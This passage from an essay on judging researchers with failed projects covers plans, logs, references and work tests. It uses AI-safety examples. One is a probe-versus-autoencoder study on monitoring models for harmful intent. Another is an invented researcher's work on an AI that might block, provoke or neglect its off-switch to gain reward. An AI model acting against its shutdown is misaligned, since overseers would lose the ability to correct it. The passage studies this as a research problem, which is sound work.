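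The team reasoned that if the tools really found a model's concepts, they should help with a practical task. The task was to detect when a user wants to do harm, even if they disguise the request with a trick the detector has never seen. The team compared the tools with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

The probe was almost perfect, including on the new tricks. A detector that used a single part from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 parts could fit them, but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

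Readers learned that linear probes are a promising way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour and take little compute. They also learned that autoencoders can help find flaws in a dataset. In this case, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, which a detector could have relied on. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

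Sam Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten a probe on this task, so the result was weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looked. A team member answered that they had changed direction because of several failed attempts, not just this one. The forum's editors featured the post partly because it reported a negative result and seemed well calibrated about how much to conclude from it.

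Later work mostly supports the team's pessimism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, tested four designs on artificial data with known features, and three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

Smith and colleagues already had jobs at DeepMind, so their post is a poor guide to what a newcomer's post would achieve. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is a closer case. It reached a similar negative conclusion and was published at ICML. Kantamneni and Engels, the two lead authors, did the work in a MATS stream, as they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A null result can therefore become a top-venue paper, at least when it concerns a widely used method.

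### Plans and logs

A dated plan can prove that a project was a long shot, which a write-up made after the fact can't do. If the researcher wrote at the start that the idea had a 15% chance of working, an evaluator has a reason not to treat the missing paper as a failure at something easy. The difficulty of the project made a large difference in the earlier example of strong and weak researchers.

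A researcher without papers can show a written research plan, which takes an afternoon to write. It should name the question, the first steps, the odds of success and the result that would make the researcher stop. It also needs a date that the researcher can't change later, and emailing the plan to a mentor provides one. Anyone who has applied for a grant already has such a plan, with a dated copy on file at the funder.

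The stated odds become more useful over several projects. Six failures in a row are unremarkable for someone who gave each project a 20% chance of success. But if they gave each a 60% chance, all six should fail only about 0.4% of the time, so they may be a poor judge of their own ideas or bad at carrying them out.

A researcher could cheat by giving every plan a 5% chance of success, to excuse failure in advance. Having to use the same plan to apply for funding discourages this, since few funders will pay for an idea that its author thinks is hopeless. An evaluator can also ask the mentor what odds they would have given.

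A research log is a record of what someone tried each day or week. It mostly provides evidence of effort, which evaluators can't see in Gross and Bergstrom's model. A log takes a few minutes a day to keep, but it can make busywork look like progress. Evaluators are unlikely to read nine months of entries, but they could pick two or three at random and ask the applicant to explain them.

### Code and forum posts

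Code can show that an experiment ran, and it lets a reader check whether a bug caused a null result. Cleaning up and documenting the code takes time. NeurIPS recommends that authors in the reproducibility track deposit their code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier. Code is weaker evidence that someone chose a good question, and a shared codebase may not show who had the ideas.

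A forum post takes about as much work as a short paper but can be published without waiting for a deadline. If experts comment, their objections and the author's replies serve as a public review, as they did under the DeepMind post. Many posts get no expert comments. Votes and attention also depend on how popular the subject is and whether readers know the author, so a quiet reception is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

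### References from people who watched

A mentor who saw a project fail can say whether the researcher worked hard, noticed problems early and had good ideas about what to do next. Getting this reference takes almost no effort, but it isn't available to researchers who worked alone.

The best evidence that recommenders' judgements are informative comes from biomedicine. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 PhD students at the University of North Carolina. When the students applied, their recommenders, mostly former research supervisors, had rated them from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average).

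| First-author papers during the PhD | Average rating from recommenders |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1.60 |
| None, but a middle author on at least one paper | 1.93 |
| None, and not a middle author either | 1.82 |

Grades, test scores, months of research experience and interviews with professors showed no link with later papers. The ratings were linked to later papers, but only the difference between the first two rows was statistically clear. Since all the students had been admitted, they may have varied too little on the other measures for a link to show. The study also measured success by papers, so it can't show whether recommenders recognise good researchers who don't publish.

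References are biased in predictable ways. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that applicants choose people who like them, and that many people decline if they could only write a weak letter. The writer's personality may also affect the letter more than the applicant's ability does. An employer can reduce these problems by phoning the writer and asking about specific events, such as what the applicant did in the week the main idea failed.

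### Work tests, interviews and talks

Personnel psychologists have compared ways to choose employees for decades. They measure a method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarise their 2022 re-analysis of this research in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In a structured interview, every applicant typically gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. Personnel psychologists call a work test a "work sample test".

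Validity varies between workplaces, so the table also gives a low value that about nine in ten workplaces would exceed. The last column converts the average validity into the chance of picking the better of two applicants, assuming normal distributions.

| Method | Average validity | Low value | Picks the better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
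| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

An influential 1998 review estimated the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance at 0.54, the highest of any hiring method it compared. Sackett and colleagues later lowered most such estimates, partly because earlier researchers had over-corrected for range restriction.

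Even the best of these methods is far from reliable, but employers can combine them. Six common methods together, including structured interviews and tests of general mental ability, reached a validity of 0.61, which corresponds to picking the better of two applicants 71% of the time. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) found that a fixed formula predicts performance substantially better than evaluators who form an overall impression from the same information.

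These figures apply only roughly to research jobs, because they are averages over many occupations and about 80% of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job. The ranking probably carries over better than the exact numbers, since asking everyone the same relevant questions should help in any occupation. The table has no figure for publication counts, so it can't show whether a work test is a better signal than a list of papers.

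Work tests probably predict engineering better than they predict research. An applicant can debug training code in a few hours, but can't show in that time whether they would pick a good problem and stay with it for two years. Sackett and colleagues distinguish what people can do at full effort for a short time from what they typically do over a long period, and a timed test mainly measures the first. They also note that work samples don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A physicist who could learn machine learning in three months may fail the test today. A bad test can also add little. MATS found that its coding test barely improved on its application score as a predictor of mentors' rankings.

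A researcher whose project failed may best show their understanding by giving a talk and taking questions, as in the chalk talks some theorists propose. The talk takes a few days to prepare and an hour or more of several people's time. It can mislead by favoring fluent speakers over nervous ones. Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones (correlations of 0.42 and 0.19), which suggests that interviewers should agree on some questions beforehand. They could ask every candidate which result surprised them most, what would have changed their mind, and what they would try with another six months.

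### A nine-month failure on two pages

Noor, an invented researcher, spent nine months on a conceptual project and has no paper. She worked on a simplified version of a problem that alignment theorists have studied for years. Her two-page account of the project has four parts.

The question is whether we can define an AI system that has no preference about whether people switch it off. The system earns points for doing its job, so one idea is to also give it points for being switched off. In the first week's plan, Noor estimated a 15% chance of success.

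Suppose the system expects to earn 10 more points by working. If it gets 8 points for being switched off, it gains 2 by blocking the switch, and if it gets 12, it gains 2 by provoking people to use the switch. Giving it exactly 10 removes both motives. But the system then gains nothing from having a working switch, so it won't give up even 0.1 points to repair a broken one. Noor says earlier researchers had already found this flaw.

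Her own idea was to give the system an extra reward for keeping the switch in working order. A reward of 0.5 outweighs the loss from a repair that takes away 0.1 points of useful work, but not from one that takes away 0.8. A reward of 5 outweighs both, but the system would then give up almost 5 points of useful work to guard the switch. She tried four versions over five months, and each had the same problem.

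The right payment always depended on what it would cost to keep the switch working in that situation, so the designers would have to foresee every way the switch could break, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Noor's plan had listed this as a reason to stop.

**What others should not repeat.** Looking for a better payment size is a waste of time. Her argument doesn't cover systems that value the switch because it tells them what people want, so those are still worth trying.

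| Part of the account | Explanation of the thin record that it makes less likely | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The project was routine and should have produced a paper | She made up the 15% afterwards |
| The attempts | She did very little, couldn't do the mathematics or didn't know earlier work | Someone else did the thinking |
| The reason for stopping | She got bored, or didn't notice that the idea had failed | A stronger researcher would have stopped in a month |
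| What others should not repeat | She learned nothing and has no idea what to do next | The lesson matters to very few people |

Settling most of the doubts in the last column takes evidence from outside the account. The emailed plan settles the first. A mentor can say whose ideas they were, and a log can show when she found each flaw. The hardest doubt to settle is whether a better researcher would have been faster, and an employer may have to ask someone who has worked on the same problem.

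### What AI has made cheaper to fake

Null-result write-ups are the clearest case. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers, produced by its AI system without human editing, to the ICBINB workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' permission. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that one, about a training method that didn't help, got an average score of 6.33, above the usual bar for acceptance. The company then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Staff had picked the three best papers from a larger set and judged none good enough for the main conference. AI systems have become much more capable since then.

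That paper at least described experiments the system had run. A dishonest applicant could ask an AI system to write up a null result without running any experiments. Readers would have less reason to suspect it than a spectacular success, because if they tried the idea and it failed, that would match the paper. The editors of TMLR think papers written by current AI systems with little human involvement are unlikely to meet their standard for clear and interesting findings, but that may soon change.

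The same reasoning applies to other written evidence, although there is less data on it. An applicant can now use AI to produce tidy code or a thoughtful-looking forum post in an afternoon, and could use it to write nine months of log entries with plausible dead ends. Dates on an applicant's own files prove little, since the applicant can change them. Take-home work tests have the same weakness, as in Qian and Yu's model.

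AI can write a reference letter, but it can't easily supply a known researcher who will answer the phone and describe what they saw. A copy of the plan in a funder's inbox is also hard to fake later. Talks are safest in person, because an applicant on a video call could read answers from another screen.

An employer can also use a conversation to check evidence that is easier to produce. An interviewer could ask Noor what happens if the system gets the extra payment only after it repairs the switch. Someone who had spent nine months on the problem should quickly see that the system might break the switch on purpose.
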